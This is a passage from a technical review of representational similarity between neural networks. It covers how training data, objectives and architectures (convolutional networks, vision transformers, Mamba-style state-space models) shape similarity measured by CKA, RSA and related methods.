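A better test would start from models that differ only in their objective. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained such a pair on the same 50 million tokens of simple stories, for 20,000 steps each. The next-token model began 99.8% of its stories with the same word, while 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. Comparing the hidden layers of two such models, each trained from several random starts, would show how much the objective alone makes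 their representations differ.

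## Training experiments that vary the data

Two training sets can differ in quantity (how many examples there are), content (what the examples show), diversity (how much the examples differ from one another) and order (when the network sees them). In small experiments, researchers have varied quantity, content and order more or less one at a time. Diversity is harder to isolate because changing the content usually changes the diversity too.

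### Shared examples and shared tasks

Developers train their models separately, but often on partly the same data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that the language models Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo draw on overlapping collections that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia. Image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP also share much of their data. Some of the similarity among released models may come from this overlap.

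Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks and varied the share of training data that the two had in common, from none to all. The pairs were image classifiers (ResNet-18), small language models (nanoGPT), or variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. They also varied how much the two networks' tasks overlapped, and compared the trained networks with CKA.

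CKA tended to rise as data or tasks overlapped more, and the link was strongest when both overlapped. The mutual information between overlap and CKA was 0.360 for data alone, 0.566 for tasks alone and 0.747 for both. The trend had exceptions on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if they are unrelated. The three figures therefore measure how reliably overlap predicts similarity, but not how much similarity it adds. If CKA rose perfectly regularly from 0.80 to 0.81 as overlap increased, the mutual information would be as high as for an equally regular rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The figures also don't establish that tasks matter more than data, because the test of tasks alone used a different dataset.

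Vu, Li and colleagues extended the work to large language models and image generators in *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, presented in 2026. They found a positive association in many settings, with clear evidence in classification and weaker trends in language generation. In their summary, they no longer describe the combination of data and tasks as the strongest case, so that part of the earlier finding is less secure.

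The task results are only indirect evidence about Huh and colleagues' multitask argument, which concerns how many tasks each model has to solve. These experiments instead varied how many tasks two models shared.

Training sets can share content without sharing examples. Two random halves of a photograph collection have no picture in common, but they contain the same kinds of object in about the same proportions, so two networks trained on them could become very similar. A stricter test of whether networks converge on different data needs training sets with different kinds of content.

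### Language models trained on different languages

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared language models each trained on a single language. Their main set was nine models from the Goldfish family, one per language, which gives 36 pairs. These models share a transformer design and training recipe, but each has its own vocabulary and training text, and the texts are not translations of one another. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the training text of the eight non-English models, too little to explain the results.

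Zhou and colleagues compared models in pairs, giving each model the same sentences in its own language. They combined the vectors of a sentence's tokens into one vector, giving more weight to later tokens, and computed linear CKA across the sentences. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 when the sentences were correctly paired and 0.17 when the pairing was shuffled. If 0.17 is used as the threshold in Gröger and colleagues' rescaling, the corrected score is about 0.73. This score is approximate because Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences once for each pair of models instead of hundreds of times.

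Agreement on individual words was much lower. The average CKA between the vectors of words that translate each other was 0.38, compared with 0.03 for shuffled words. Averaging over a sentence may remove much of what is particular to each language, such as word order and inflection.

CKA still varied with the languages used. It was 0.82 between the English and German models and 0.64 between the Chinese and Arabic models. Across the 36 pairs, syntactic distance between the languages was the best single predictor of CKA (rank correlation −0.64). Pairs of models that predicted the test sentences better also tended to have higher CKA, but syntactic distance remained the stronger predictor when both were in the same regression.

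A high CKA does not show which transformation connects two models, so Zhou and colleagues fitted a single rotation from one model's sentence vectors to the other's and tested it on new sentences. With the rotation, the nearest vector in the second model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible maps, including a small neural network, did worse.

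They then used the rotation to move information from one model to another. For example, they might give the English model "The capital of Japan is" and the German model the same sentence about France. They would then replace the German model's vectors for "France" with the English model's rotated vectors for "Japan". In 85% of such cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the capital of the country in the English sentence. The figure was 98% when the replacement vectors came from the German model itself, and about 50% for random ones. Raising an answer's probability is a weaker effect than making it the most probable answer. The researchers also chose the layer at which the replacement began partly by how well it worked, which somewhat inflates the percentages.

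These models had no training text in common, so shared examples cannot explain their agreement, but shared subject matter might. French and Chinese texts both describe cities, families, weather and football, and the experiment changed the language far more than the subject matter. It therefore cannot show whether models trained on texts about different things would also agree.

An earlier study, *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025), found a similar result with a different kind of model. It compared three BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, one trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese. The models had the same architecture and similar numbers of parameters, and their representations shared much of their structure.

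Differences in data content can also make representations diverge when models start from the same weights. *One Model to Translate Them All* (2026) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on translation data for different languages. CKA between the copies was often above 0.95 on the source text, even in layer 36, but fell below 0.20 in some cases on the translations. The shared starting weights probably explain much of the agreement on the source text, so the high CKA there is weak evidence about separately trained models.

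### More text from the same languages

The Goldfish family can also be used to test the effect of data quantity, because each language has models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text. Zhou and colleagues found that average CKA between languages rose with each increase in data.

The models also grow from 39 million to 125 million parameters in the step from 10 to 100 megabytes, so that step does not isolate the effect of data. The other two steps keep the architecture fixed, so a change in layer width cannot explain the rise in similarity. They are fairly clean evidence that more data makes models more alike. But more text can also mean more training updates, so the rise may come partly from longer training.

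The Goldfish result is more useful for identifying a cause than the similar trend among released models, but it covers only small models and small amounts of text. Zhou and colleagues found similar agreement among five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, with an average CKA of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences, but those models differ in architecture and training data as well as language.

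### Photographs, cells and satellite images

Vision researchers can vary the content of training data much more drastically. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, from scratch on different kinds of image. One copy was trained on "human-centric" photographs from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, another on microscope images of cells, and the third on satellite images. Each copy had 300 million parameters and was trained on 10 million images for 5 million updates.

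The researchers compared the models with human brains, not with one another. They used functional MRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography recordings from four, all made while the people looked at photographs. The main measure, the encoding score, works as follows:

1. Give the model the photographs that the people saw.
2. On part of the photographs, fit a linear map from the model's activity to the brain activity.
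3. Use the map to predict brain activity for the remaining photographs.
4. Correlate the predictions with the recordings.

Two other scores measure whether the model's layers follow the brain's order of processing. The spatial score is high if early layers best predict the visual areas at the back of the brain and late layers best predict areas further forward. The temporal score is high if early layers match the brain's first responses to a picture and late layers match the later ones.

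All three scores rose during training for every kind of image, so even a model trained only on cell or satellite images became somewhat more brain-like. The model trained on human-centric photographs ended training with significantly higher scores on all three. It had this advantage in both V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and a prefrontal area.

Raugel and colleagues varied model size separately, using 1.7 billion human-centric photographs:

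| Parameters | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The increases are statistically significant but small. A model about fifty times larger gained 0.011, mostly from better predictions of higher-level areas. Training length had a larger effect. In a separate analysis of a 7-billion-parameter model, training roughly tripled the encoding score, which reached half its final value after about 2% of training.

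All of this is agreement with brains, from which agreement between models can only be inferred, and the inference is weak. If one model's predictions correlate with a brain signal at a, and another model's predictions correlate with the same signal at b, the correlation r between the two sets of predictions must satisfy

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\ \le\ r\ \le\ ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The highest correlation at any point in the brain was about 0.45. If two models both reached that value, the correlation between their predictions could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1, so the models could be capturing different parts of the brain's response. Comparing the three models directly on a common set of images would show whether they are.

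The model trained on human-centric images may also owe some of its advantage to the test pictures. People in both recording studies looked at ordinary scenes and objects, which resemble that model's training images far more than they resemble cells or satellite views. Recordings of people looking at satellite images would help to test this explanation.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of image source. The three training sets contain the same number of images, but photographs from Instagram probably vary more than images of stained cells do. Comparing the 300-million-parameter models trained on 10 million and on 1.7 billion photographs would come closer to testing the effect of quantity, although the researchers also used different batch sizes for them (2,048 and 4,096). Testing diversity would require training models on equal numbers of images drawn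 from narrow and broad selections of the same source.

### True labels and random labels

Another way to change the data is to keep the images and shuffle their labels. Morcos and colleagues trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. Since no rule connects an image to its shuffled label, the second group could only memorise the training set. Both groups reached a training loss close to zero.

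Projection-weighted CCA showed no difference in the early layers between networks that generalised and networks that memorised. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. Two memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to a generalising network, even though they had learned the same labels.

Chance similarity is unlikely to explain this, because the groups had the same layer widths and the researchers compared them on the same images. However, cosine and Euclidean distance, which are sensitive to how each network happens to arrange its units, did not reveal the difference.

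Networks whose final outputs agree on the training set can still disagree on new images. Within each group, the networks gave nearly identical outputs on the training images because they had fit the labels. On new images, only the generalising networks agreed with one another. Many functions fit a random labelling, and the networks trained on random labels had evidently learned different ones.

In stitching experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that the first half of a network trained on fully random labels was a poor replacement for the first half of a normal network. Morcos and colleagues found equal similarity only in the early layers, so both results can hold if the networks start to differ before the midpoint.

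This experiment isolates the relation between images and labels, since the number and content of the photographs stayed the same. A learnable relation makes the networks' later layers more alike. This does not imply that, among networks trained on real labels, those that generalise better also have more similar representations.

### Switching languages during training

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, tested whether data from early in training leaves a lasting mark. They based the experiment on international adoption, in which a child stops hearing one language and learns another. They trained speech recognition networks of 109 million parameters on one language, then abruptly switched to another. They used about 1,000 hours of recordings in each of French, German and English, and trained at least three networks per condition. They kept the learning rate from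 falling late in training, because smaller updates could have preserved early features artificially.

One network trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript had fallen to 25.9%. Its accuracy with shuffled audio was 25.4%, so it was barely using the German audio. Its final French accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for networks trained only on French.

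The researchers then used RSA on 500 German recordings to look for remaining traces of German. They measured the switched networks' similarity to German-only networks on a scale where 0% is the similarity between a German-only and a French-only network, and 100% is the similarity between two networks trained on the same language. This similarity settled at 8.3% in the first four of the twelve encoder layers, which process the sound before the decoder turns it into text. The later layers showed almost no trace of German.

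The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9% to 13.7%. Networks that switched from English to French and never received German scored 6.3%. Much of the trace may therefore reflect sounds that English and German share. RSA alone could not distinguish experience with German from experience with a related language.

Retraining on German gave clearer evidence. Networks that had started with German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than the French-only networks, and in 12.8% fewer than those that had started with English. Swapping the first layers between German-first and French-only networks reduced this advantage more than swapping later layers did. The small difference in representation therefore affected how quickly the networks learned German.

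Averaged over four language switches, the trace was largest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and slightly smaller after 8,400. The exception was the switch from English to French, where longer initial training left a stronger trace.

The French-only networks never received German data, so these results show the effect of past exposure, not of order alone. Isolating the effect of order requires training both networks on the same examples.

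### The same data in a different order

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, compared pairs of small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair began with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes and then 5 to 9 for ten passes, while the other learned the two groups in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same sequence. This last phase matters because a network's most recent task can otherwise dominate its behaviour.

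Mutlu measured the remaining difference as one minus the average linear CKA of two hidden layers. He counted two networks as matched in behaviour once both had at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

| Condition | Pairs | Mean difference in representation |
|---|---|---|
| When accuracy first matched | 16 of 20 | 0.139 |
| After 10,000 shared updates | 20 | 0.153 |
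| After 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.190 |

After 50,000 updates, the average accuracy gap was only 0.18 percentage points, but the networks still gave different answers for 2.9% of the test images. By then, the shared phase was more than ten times as long as the two earlier phases together. The difference in representation seems to grow in the table, but with five pairs the increase could be chance. The results do show that the difference did not fade over this period.

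One possible explanation is that the two orders involve different labels at each stage. Mutlu checked this by replacing the two groups of digits with upright and rotated versions of all ten digits. All five pairs in this version matched in accuracy, and their representations differed by 0.162 on average.

The difference had little effect on how much class information the networks held. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on one hidden layer of each network. With 500 labelled examples per digit, accuracy differed by an average of 0.09 percentage points between networks that had learned different digits first. With 50 examples, it differed by 0.58 points. The information was present in both networks but slightly easier to extract from one of them when labels were scarce.

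The networks' activation function may cause part of the persistence. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, and its incoming weights then receive no training signal. Mutlu separately tested LeakyReLU, which lets a small signal through. After 50,000 updates, the difference in representation was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU. It was smaller with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, though a paired t-test did not reach significance (p = 0.097). The absence of weight decay may also have contributed, because Braun and colleagues' linear networks had much less freedom in the hidden layer when their weights had to be small.

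The size of the 0.139 difference is hard to judge because Mutlu's controls do not include pairs of networks with the same history but different random starts, which also differ. If those pairs differed by about 0.14 on average, reversing the order would matter no more than changing the seed. Chance similarity is a minor concern, since with at most 128 units per layer and 2,000 probe images, unrelated noise would score about 0.06 at most.

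MNIST is also an easy task, and many different solutions reach nearly the same accuracy on it. A network trained on a single pass through a large, varied dataset might retain less of the effect of its early training, or its early layers might still preserve that effect, as they did in the speech networks. To repeat the reversed-order experiment with language models, researchers would need to train two copies from the same starting weights on the same documents in different orders, then give both the same long final phase of training.

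## Convolutional networks and vision transformers compared

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small square of neighbouring positions, often 3 × 3. After L layers of 3 × 3 convolutions, an output depends on a square of the image 2L + 1 pixels wide. Early layers can therefore respond only to local detail, and ten layers cover a width of 21 pixels. The width grows faster if the network lowers the resolution of its feature maps. If the fifth layer halves the resolution, each later layer adds four pixels instead of two, and ten layers cover 31.

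A vision transformer has no such limit. With 16-pixel patches, an image 224 pixels wide becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each with its own vector, or token. Every attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes a new vector for patch i:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here v<sub>j</sub> is a vector that the head computes from the token of patch j, and the weight a<sub>ij</sub> depends on the tokens of both patches. The formula does not favour nearby patches, so the first layer can already combine opposite corners of the image. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) notes that going deeper into a vision transformer therefore does not mean moving from small areas of the image to large ones, unlike in a convolutional network.

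The usual models also differ in how their layers change with depth and in how they classify images. A ResNet (a convolutional residual network) lowers its resolution and adds filters at several points, which divide it into stages, while a standard vision transformer keeps the same number and width of tokens throughout. A ResNet averages over all positions before classifying, whereas the standard transformer classifies from the final vector of an extra "class token" that belongs to no patch.

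### Stages and uniform layers

The most detailed comparison is *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), which covers two ResNets and four vision transformers. Except in tests of the effect of data, all six models had learned to label images from JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million pictures, so their data and objective matched. The paper uses a debiased form of linear CKA, so chance similarity from wide layers is a minor concern.

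Within a transformer, nearly all layers had similar representations, even those far apart. The ResNets' layers split into lower and higher stages that were much less similar to each other. But Nguyen and colleagues found long runs of similar layers in oversized ResNets too.

Raghu and colleagues then compared layers across the two architectures, counting normalisation and activation steps as layers. Roughly the lower half of a ResNet matched the lowest quarter of a transformer. For example, the lowest 60 layers of ResNet-50 matched about 25 layers of ViT-B/32, a mid-sized transformer with 32-pixel patches. The upper half of the ResNet matched about the next third of the transformer. The transformer's last layers did not closely match any part of the ResNet, probably because they mainly change the class token, which a ResNet lacks.

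To find out what keeps a transformer's layers alike, the researchers examined its skip connections, which add the output of each attention or feed-forward step to its input. They divided the size of the input by the size of what the step added. This ratio was much higher in the transformer than in the ResNet, so each step changed the transformer's representation less. The ratio also varied with depth, as the class token stayed almost fixed in the first half of the transformer while the patch tokens changed, and the reverse happened in the second half.

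They also trained transformers without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block had little in common with the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle. This is causal evidence that skip connections produce the uniform structure. But ResNets also have skip connections, so these do not fully explain the contrast between the two architectures. The contrast may arise partly because ResNets change resolution and width between stages and so cannot pass a representation from one stage to the next unchanged.

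Attention is not essential for the transformer-like pattern. In preliminary tests, Raghu and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, which combines patches using fixed learned weights instead of attention, was organised more like a transformer than like a ResNet. Like transformers, MLP-Mixer mixes information across the whole image and keeps a constant shape from layer to layer, and the tests do not separate the effects of these two properties.

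"Uniform" is also only a rough description. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, compared each token's vectors at different layers and found that transformer layers fall into a few consecutive phases. They imitated the released model DINOv2 with only two distinct blocks, each applied many times in a row, and kept 96% of its ImageNet accuracy. DINOv2 kept its accuracy when they swapped layers within a phase but lost it when they swapped layers between phases.

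Training settings also affect this structure. When Jacobs and colleagues trained small transformers with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training, similarity between layers rose with the share of layers skipped. Measured differences between a transformer and a ResNet can therefore reflect training settings as well as architecture.

### Attention distance and the amount of data

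Raghu and colleagues measured how much transformers use their ability to combine distant patches. For each head, they averaged the distance between patches i and j, weighted by a<sub>ij</sub>, over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads drew mostly on nearby patches and others on the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads drew on the whole image.

The researchers took groups of heads from the first block, ordered from most local to most global, and compared each group's output with the lower layers of a ResNet. CKA fell steadily as average attention distance rose, so the local heads resembled the ResNet most. A transformer thus computes something like early convolutional features, along with features that an early convolutional layer cannot compute.

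A second test measured how strongly each part of the image influences the centre of a layer's output. The area that influenced the centre grew gradually with depth in ResNets, while in transformers it was larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network. Each transformer token still depended strongly on its own patch because skip connections carry the patch's information forward.

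Whether local heads appear depends on the training data. Two large transformers, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, did not develop them in their lowest layers when trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, and their accuracy was much lower than with JFT-300M. The smaller ViT-B/32 developed local heads on ImageNet alone and performed about as well as with JFT-300M. A large transformer needs enough data to learn the local mixing that is built into convolution.

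Lower layers nevertheless need less data than higher ones. Raghu and colleagues trained transformers on fractions of JFT-300M and compared them with one trained on all of it. With 3% of the images, the lower layers were already very similar to the fully trained model's, while the higher layers needed far more images, especially in the larger model. This fits the ImageNet result, because 3% of JFT-300M is about nine million images, seven times as many as in ImageNet.

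The match between the two architectures also depends on the size of the training dataset. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) reports that a transformer needs more of its layers to reach the representations of a ResNet when it is trained on a small dataset than when it is trained on a large one. The match between half a ResNet and a quarter of a transformer therefore holds only for models trained on plenty of data.

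### Where location survives

Object detection requires locating objects as well as identifying them, so Raghu and colleagues compared individual tokens in the final block with patches of the original image. In the transformer, a token from the interior of the image was most similar to the patch at its own position, whereas in the ResNet, the vector at a given position was about equally similar to patches over a broad area.

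A vision transformer's final tokens are tied to their positions largely because of how the model classifies, rather than because of attention. When the researchers trained a transformer to classify from the average of its tokens, as a ResNet does with its spatial features, the final tokens were much less tied to their positions. Averaging makes every token contribute directly to the classification, which encourages each one to carry information about the whole image. With a class token, the patch tokens can keep mostly local information.

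Tests with linear classifiers, trained on single tokens with ten labelled images per class, supported this explanation. Patch tokens from the upper layers gave good accuracy in the ResNet and in the transformer with averaging, but not in the standard transformer, where accuracy was poor. Changing the last step thus nearly removed a difference that had seemed to separate the two architectures.

### Do layers at the same relative depth match?

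Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, extended the layer-by-layer comparison to newer models. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each image's nearest neighbour in model A and finds its rank among that image's neighbours in model B:

$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A=1\big\rangle$$

N is the number of images, r is a neighbour's rank, and the angle brackets denote an average. If A's nearest neighbours rank 1,000th on average in B among 10,000 images, the score is 0.2. Scores near 0 mean that A's neighbours predict B's well, and unrelated models score about 1. The score can differ by direction because A may contain information that B lacks.

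The main comparison used four models: ViT and ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network), both trained to classify images; DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer; and iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel. In most pairs of models, layers best matched layers at a similar relative depth. The exception was iGPT, whose layers were so similar to one another that a given layer of another model predicted all of them about equally well.

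This rule agrees with the 2021 study on the order of the layers but not on their exact positions, since in that study the lower half of the ResNet matched only a quarter of the transformer. The studies used different convolutional networks and measures, and counting normalisation steps as layers also changes relative positions. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) also supports some shift in position. It compared layers with a table of which objects tend to occur together. A vision transformer strongly resembled the table by its middle layers, while a ResNet did so to a similar degree only in deeper layers.

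ConvNeXt's representations also changed less smoothly with depth. Its middle layer had an imbalance of about 0.2 with layer 5, 0.3 with layer 6 and less than 0.2 with layer 7, whereas the transformers' scores changed gradually. Using more images did not remove these jumps. In tests with linear classifiers, different object classes were easiest to detect at different ConvNeXt layers, and accuracy for a single class could rise and fall repeatedly with depth.

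Mahaut and Baroni found that model size mattered for ConvNeXt but hardly for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. DINOv3 transformers with 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters all followed the relative-depth rule. In the three smaller ConvNeXt models, with 29 to 198 million parameters, the early and late layers resembled only their immediate neighbours, and imbalance between layers reached 0.9.

They suggest that the forced locality of convolution may cause these jumps. Locality can't be the whole cause, however, because a ConvNeXt trained with the DINOv3 method was markedly smoother than an ordinary ConvNeXt of similar size, though still less smooth than the transformers. DINOv3 training changes both the objective and the amount of data, so either could explain the improvement.

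The objective had a clearer effect on what the late layers kept. The researchers counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared simple properties with it, such as colour warmth or density of edges. In early layers, the proportion was above 48% in every model, compared with 15.2% for random neighbours. It fell with depth in the two classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt, but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. On this test, ViT was more similar to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, than to the other two transformers.

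### Which measures tell the families apart

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) and its longer companion, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), study the same 35 vision models, all trained on the same images, ImageNet-1k. The researchers sorted the models into six families: supervised and self-supervised convolutional networks, supervised and self-supervised transformers, ConvNeXt, and Swin. ConvNeXt borrows design ideas from transformers, while Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, which shift between layers.

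For each similarity measure, they calculated how well it separated pairs within a family from pairs in different families:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

Here μ is the average similarity and σ<sup>2</sup> its variance. If pairs within families average 0.8, pairs across families average 0.6 and both standard deviations are 0.1, then d′ is 2. The longer study gives these averages over the pairs of families:

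| Measure | What it compares or allows | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | distances between inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | inner products between inputs | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | matching of individual units, including partial matches | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | the best rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | any linear map from one model to the other | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | linear maps of both models | 1.55 |
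| SVCCA | linear maps of both models, after removing weak directions | 1.02 |

The measures that allow more flexible maps separate the families less well. The families may hold similar information in linearly readable form, but with that information accounting for different amounts of variance in each. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the weak separation instead reflects limitations of the flexible measures. Chance similarity has little effect on CKA here, because unrelated noise would score less than 0.08 with 50,000 images, even at a width of 4,096 units.

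d′ measures how consistently a similarity measure detects the difference between families, so a high value does not mean that the difference is large. If similarity averaged 0.90 within families and 0.88 between them, with standard deviations of 0.005, d′ would be 4, about the same as for RSA. Even RSA did not separate the families perfectly. Wu and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, so a random pair of models from the same family scored higher than a random pair from different families 93% of the time.

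Wu and colleagues also assume, as they acknowledge, that a good measure should separate the families. If two architectures have converged, a measure that fails to separate them is correct. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing a measure that is sensitive to architecture, but not for deciding whether the architectures have converged.

### Where the hybrids fall

Wu and colleagues combined all the measures to group the models, using similarity network fusion, which turns each measure's scores into a network of links between models and repeatedly strengthens links that several measures support. Supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers formed separate groups, but self-supervised ResNets grouped more closely with self-supervised transformers than with supervised ResNets.

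ConvNeXt and Swin grouped with transformers trained as masked autoencoders, rather than simply falling between the two older families. Wu and colleagues suggest that modernising an architecture and training by reconstruction lead to related solutions. Similar training recipes could also explain why ConvNeXt and Swin grouped together, since models trained on the same images can still differ in optimiser, image augmentation and length of training.

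The grouping by objective is less certain than the separation of the families. RSA alone gave a coarse split between convolutional networks and transformers, and several other measures gave no stable groups. Fusion raised d′ to 12.42, but it is designed to sharpen groups, so this figure does not mean the families are three times as far apart as RSA indicates. With CIFAR-10 images as the probe set, the supervised groups stayed the same but the self-supervised ones changed.

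### A check on electrocardiograms

*Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) used CKA to compare four electrocardiogram models: two transformers, a convolutional network, and a state-space model with a convolutional first stage. The two transformers were very similar in both early and late layers, although one learned by reconstructing hidden parts of the signal and the other by predicting representations of those parts. The convolutional network differed strongly from all the others.

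That seems to favour architecture over objective as the explanation, but the two transformers also learned from the same 174,000 recordings. Shared data was not enough to make models similar in this set. The convolutional network and the state-space model both learned from a separate collection of 10.7 million recordings and still differed, though their objectives differed too. The comparison also used a version of CKA with a fixed distance scale, so its scores can depend on the overall size of each model's activations.

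Within each model, the pattern was closer to the one for images. Each transformer's middle blocks were nearly identical to one another, as in the vision transformers. But much of the convolutional network's middle section was also uniform, so the contrast between staged and uniform layers was weaker than Raghu and colleagues had found.

### The difference that remains

Convolutional networks and transformers trained on the same data with the same objective still differ, but the difference appears to be moderate on ordinary photographs. In the models trained on JFT-300M, most layers of each architecture had counterparts in the other, at different depths. The models trained on ImageNet-1k could be told apart mainly by measures that depend on distances or individual units. None of these studies compares the difference between architectures with the difference between two random starts of one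 architecture, so the size of the architectural difference can't be stated more exactly.

Changing the training objective often affects representational similarity more than changing the architecture does, as in Shekhar and colleagues' experiments. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* also finds that architecture is a weak predictor of similarity among 64 released models.

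Comparisons with brains suggest the same thing, although two models can match a brain equally well without matching each other. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), a large controlled comparison by Conwell and colleagues found that convolutional networks and transformers match the human visual system about equally well under matched training. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that differences between architectures are largest with little pretraining and narrow as it increases. Vision transformers trained on few images lagged behind CORnet-S, a recurrent convolutional network modelled on the visual system, but could overtake it when trained on more. This would be expected if transformers have to learn the local processing that is built into convolution.

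The remaining gap also depends on the probe images. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compares VGG-19, an older convolutional network, with three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT. It scores similarity as 1 minus information imbalance. The best-matching layers of VGG-19 and the transformers scored about 0.75 on photographs of objects and about 0.5 on photographs of textures. On simple synthetic textures, VGG-19 had low similarity to the transformers, although the transformers remained highly similar to one another.

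The transformers agreed despite having different objectives, which makes architecture a plausible cause. The evidence is limited because VGG-19 was the only convolutional network, and some of the transformers were trained on different data from it. Even so, photographs of objects gave the highest agreement between the architectures, so studies that use only such photographs may underestimate how much the architectures differ.

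## Transformers and recurrent or state-space language models compared

A language model has to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a transformer, every attention head stores a key vector and a value vector for each token. When a new token arrives, the head compares that token's query vector with all the stored keys and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. These stored vectors accumulate as the text grows, so a head can use the key and value of a token thousands of positions back.

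In a selective state-space model such as Mamba, each layer keeps only its fixed-size state, which it updates at every token. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write the update as

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top}h_t$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the layer's input for token t, h<sub>t</sub> is the state and y<sub>t</sub> is what the layer reads out of the state. The model is called selective because the layer computes Δ<sub>t</sub>, B<sub>t</sub> and C<sub>t</sub> from the current token alone. The gate Δ<sub>t</sub> controls both forgetting and writing. If A is −1, a gate of 3 keeps 5% of the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a gate of 0.01 keeps 99% and writes it weakly. Even with the gate at 0.01, only about 0.005% of the original state remains after a thousand more tokens. Before the state update, a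 short convolution in each layer mixes each token with the three before it.

Comparing Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, is a good way to study the effect of this difference. Both were trained to predict the next token on the Pile, a large public text collection, and both use the same tokenizer, so their vectors for a test passage can be matched token by token. In both, each layer adds its output to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, and most of the studies below compare those vectors. But Mamba has twice as many layers as a Pythia model of similar size, because a Mamba layer combines the work of an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it. Training settings may differ too, and most comparisons use only one trained network of each kind. RWKV-4, a recurrent language model without attention, was also trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer.

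### Older recurrent networks

Researchers compared recurrent networks with transformers before Mamba existed. At that time, the usual recurrent network was the LSTM, whose new state is a nonlinear function of the old one. Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) compared the geometry of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with that of the transformers BERT and GPT-2. In 2021, Evan Hernandez and Jacob Andreas found that many attributes occupy low-dimensional linear subspaces in both ELMo and BERT.

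However, LSTMs are a poor guide to state-space models. Mamba updates each number in its state only by multiplying it by a gate and adding to it, which limits what the state can track. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved that a two-layer state-space model can recall the most recently stored bit in a sequence of any length, a task on which transformers generalise poorly. They also proved that state-space models whose gates are never negative, including Mamba, cannot tell whether a string of arbitrary length contains an even number of ones, whereas an LSTM can do both tasks.

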